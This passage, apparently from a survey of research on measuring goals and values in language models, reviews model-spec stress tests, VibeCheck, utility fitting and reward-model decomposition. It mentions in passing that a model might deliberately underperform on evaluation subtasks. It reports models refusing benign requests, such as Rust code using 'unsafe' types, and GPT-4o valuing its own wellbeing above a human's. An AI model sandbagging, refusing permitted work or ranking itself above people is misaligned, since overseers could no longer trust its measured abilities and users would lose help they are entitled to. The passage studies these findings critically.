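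The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If it makes less than full effort on both, the subtasks underestimate its ability and the score is too high. If the model deliberately underperformed on the subtasks, the inference would be invalid.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with tests of capability, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill. It then changes the environment in ways that leave the task equally difficult. The agent coped with these changes, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The study also looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity. This evidence is independent of the agent's answers, but getting it requires access to the model's internals.

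### Contrasts in values and style

In the block tasks, the researchers chose the goal. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines what models favour when two reasonable goals conflict. The team generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had compiled from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, then had language models write a request around each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A model can follow the instruction or protect the business from a bad decision.

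Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated step matched the twelve answers to points on the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. They calculated it for each of the two values and used the larger figure. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is their threshold for high disagreement. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

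When the models disagreed, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed emotional depth. However, Claude 4 Opus judged which values distinguished each response. Claude models also generated roughly two thirds of the requests, and the original list of values came from Claude's conversations. A judge model from another company, using a different list, might have found different contrasts.

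Zhang and colleagues use the disagreements mainly to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. The five OpenAI models share a published specification. All five broke it, or came close to doing so, on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of the requests on which they strongly disagreed. Some of the rules contradict each other, so a model breaks one of them whatever it does.

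This makes the contrasts harder to interpret, but they are still informative. When two models under the same specification behave differently, the specification alone can't explain the difference. Something else must have determined their behaviour where the rules did not. It could be a learned tendency to favour one value or a small accident of training, and the answers alone don't show which.

Some of the other contrasts have little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate program that screens conversations with Claude 4 Opus, but not Claude 4 Sonnet, for dangerous content. The underlying models may therefore have been equally willing to answer.

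In another case, a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Several larger models refused because they misunderstood the request, while their smaller versions complied. Someone who only counted refusals would wrongly conclude that the larger models prefer caution.

Two models can also answer differently because they have different information. When a user asked which presidential candidate to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate in July 2024, so GPT-4.1 could have named Biden only because its training data ended before then, rather than because the two models had different political leanings.

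Zhang and colleagues chose the values in advance, whereas *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for the differences. GPT-4o reads small batches of answers from two models and proposes contrasts, such as formal against friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is friendlier, once in each order. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, the program records a tie.

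The separability score is the average of these judgements, counting 1 if the first model's answer ranks higher, −1 if the second's does, and 0 for a tie. If model A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs, model B is friendlier in 20, and the other 20 are ties, the score is 0.4. The program discards contrasts that score close to zero and those on which the two judges rarely agree. Llama-3-70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. A simple classifier using the best ten contrasts could identify which model had written an answer about 80% of the time.

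In *VibeCheck*, "preference" refers to which answer users liked, not what the model favours. The contrasts it finds between models predicted users' choices only 61% of the time, so a feature can identify a model very well but matter little to users.

Dunlap and colleagues compared two models on mathematics problems that both had answered correctly, as a simple control for ability. The remaining contrasts still identified the model 97% of the time. Llama-3-405B, for example, wrote more intermediate steps than GPT-4o. But equally correct answers don't guarantee equal ability, because a weaker model may need the extra steps to reach the right result. One could test this by asking both models for short solutions and seeing which starts to make mistakes.

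It seems reasonable to call a difference a preference only if the model could have done otherwise and keeps to its choice when that means giving something up. Llama's use of bold type fails this test as it stands, because the model gives up nothing by using it and it may be a habit. Zhang and colleagues provide a better candidate. A grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, and three Claude models declined, unlike most of the other models. They could presumably have written the letter, and by declining they gave up some helpfulness to avoid what they described as blurring boundaries. This is still a preference only in the behavioural sense, since many combinations of reward and planner could produce the same refusals.

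### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Requests like these produce long answers that someone has to interpret. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoid this by describing two states of the world and asking the model which it would prefer, A or B. They used 500 descriptions, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid causing global devastation, and tested 23 models. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two options.

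The result for each pair is a proportion, such as 73% for x over y. To turn the proportions into a single ranking, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A program searches for the means and variances that best match all the observed proportions.

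If every variance is 0.5 and x's mean is 0.6 higher than y's, the formula predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. If y's mean is also 0.6 higher than z's, the predicted probability of choosing x over z is 88%. If the model chooses z instead, its answers don't fit a single ranking, and the fit gets worse. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the answers are.

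The utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. We can compare how two models rank the outcomes, but a larger utility for reducing poverty does not show that one model cares more about poverty than the other.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings of larger models also resembled each other more closely. The researchers conclude that models acquire value systems as they get larger, probably influenced by similar training data.

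#### Lives as an exchange rate

The most striking results are exchange rates. By fitting a curve to a model's utilities for different quantities of the same good, Mazeika and colleagues calculated how much of one good the model would give up for another. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The curve has the form

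U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. Suppose the slope is 0.5. A difference of 1.15 then gives e^2.3, or about ten to one.

The rate depends exponentially on utility, so small errors in utility become large errors in the rate. Mazeika and colleagues discarded curves with a mean squared error above 0.05, so the curves they kept can have a typical error of up to about 0.22. At a slope of 0.5, an error of that size changes the rate by a factor of about 1.6. This could easily reverse the order of two countries with similar rates, but it would not turn equal treatment into a ratio of ten to one.

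#### Whether the wording decides the answer

These answers may depend on how the question is worded and which option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. They also repeated the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B", and after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, far more than random rankings did.

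This is good evidence that the overall ranking isn't an accident of one prompt, but it is weaker evidence about close choices. The list contains outcomes as different as a kayak and a global disaster, so two versions of a question could produce different orderings of many similar outcomes and still correlate highly, because the extremes stay in the same order. Exchange rates between countries depend on these close comparisons.

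Averaging over both orders also removes the effect of order without showing how large it was. Suppose one model chooses x 70% of the time in either order, and another chooses x 100% of the time when x comes first and 40% when x comes second. Both average 70%, so they receive the same utilities, although the second model's usual choice depends on the order. Reporting the two orders separately would distinguish the two models.

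A larger difficulty is that the utilities may describe a role the model is playing rather than the model itself. To map political opinions, Mazeika and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The same model produced dozens of rankings, depending on the role in the prompt. A coherent ranking therefore shows that a model answers consistently in a given role, but not that it would keep the same values in another. The default role may still matter most, since it is the one most users meet.

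Ability also affects the comparison between small and large models. A model that only partly understands the options will answer inconsistently whatever it favours, and inconsistent answers make two models look less alike. Suppose the true rankings of two models correlate at 0.9. If random inconsistency accounts for half the variation in each set of measured utilities, the measured correlation is only 0.45. If it accounts for 5%, the measured correlation is about 0.86. The rankings of larger models could therefore appear to converge even if the underlying preferences were equally similar at every model size.

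None of these questions requires the model to give anything up for its answer. The open questions come closest to testing whether the model would act on its ranking, but it only has to name a painting. A stronger test would give the model a task in which pursuing the higher-ranked outcome takes effort, as measuring blocks does.

### Shared and individual preferences in reward models

Researchers can directly inspect one kind of objective, the reward model. This is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to score each response, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores. But a single score merges the preferences of people who may disagree.

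Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to separate what people share from what distinguishes them. They give person u's score for response y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and response. V contains a small set of directions in this 4,096-dimensional space, w̄ holds the weights everyone shares, and δ_u is the person's deviation from those weights. The deviation is contrastive in form because it describes what one person prefers compared with the whole group.

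The probability that a person chooses one response over another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. If the shared weights put the first response ahead by 1.0, the probability is 73%. If a particular person's deviation contributes −1.5, the difference becomes −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%. Setting every deviation to zero shows how much the deviations add to the predictions.

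To check that the method can find individual preferences, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with known tastes. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. On held-out pairs, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices correctly, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The researchers also planted opposite preferences in two groups of users from PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices. Accuracy rose from 54% without planted preferences to about 83% when they were moderately strong.

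On the real choices, the individual terms made no reliable difference in either PRISM or a second dataset, Community Alignment, where removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues tried removing the penalty that keeps the deviations small, and using only people with at least 250 recorded choices, but neither helped. When they fitted deviations for new users from five choices each, the predictions were about 1.2 points worse than with the shared weights alone.

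It is fairly clear that using this method to tailor a reward model to the people in these datasets does no better than using the shared weights alone. The method did find planted preferences of some kinds and strengths, which rules out the simplest technical explanation, that it cannot detect individual differences at all.

The result doesn't show that people want the same things. On Community Alignment, the method predicted only about 67% of held-out choices correctly, and the remaining third could reflect individual tastes as well as careless answers. The representation comes from a reward model that gives one score for everybody, so it may have lost some features on which people differ. The planted signal could not reveal this loss, because the researchers inserted it directly into the representation. They also gave it to two large groups, whereas real tastes may be weaker, vary with the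 topic, or differ from person to person in ways that a few shared directions cannot capture.

An average can also hide a large gain for a few people. If 1% of people gained ten percentage points from their own terms and nobody else gained, average accuracy would rise by 0.1 points, which is within the reported variation between runs (about 0.2 points).

It is also hard to put a learned direction into words. Eldagla and colleagues ask a language model to write pairs of responses that differ only in one concept, such as confidence or repetition, and take the average difference between their representations as that concept's direction. When they gave two language models identical instructions, the resulting directions were very similar for formatting and creativity, with cosines of at least 0.93 (1 means the same direction). For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, even though both sets of examples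 looked correct. An explanation that people "prefer less repetition" could therefore be reversed if a different model had written the examples.
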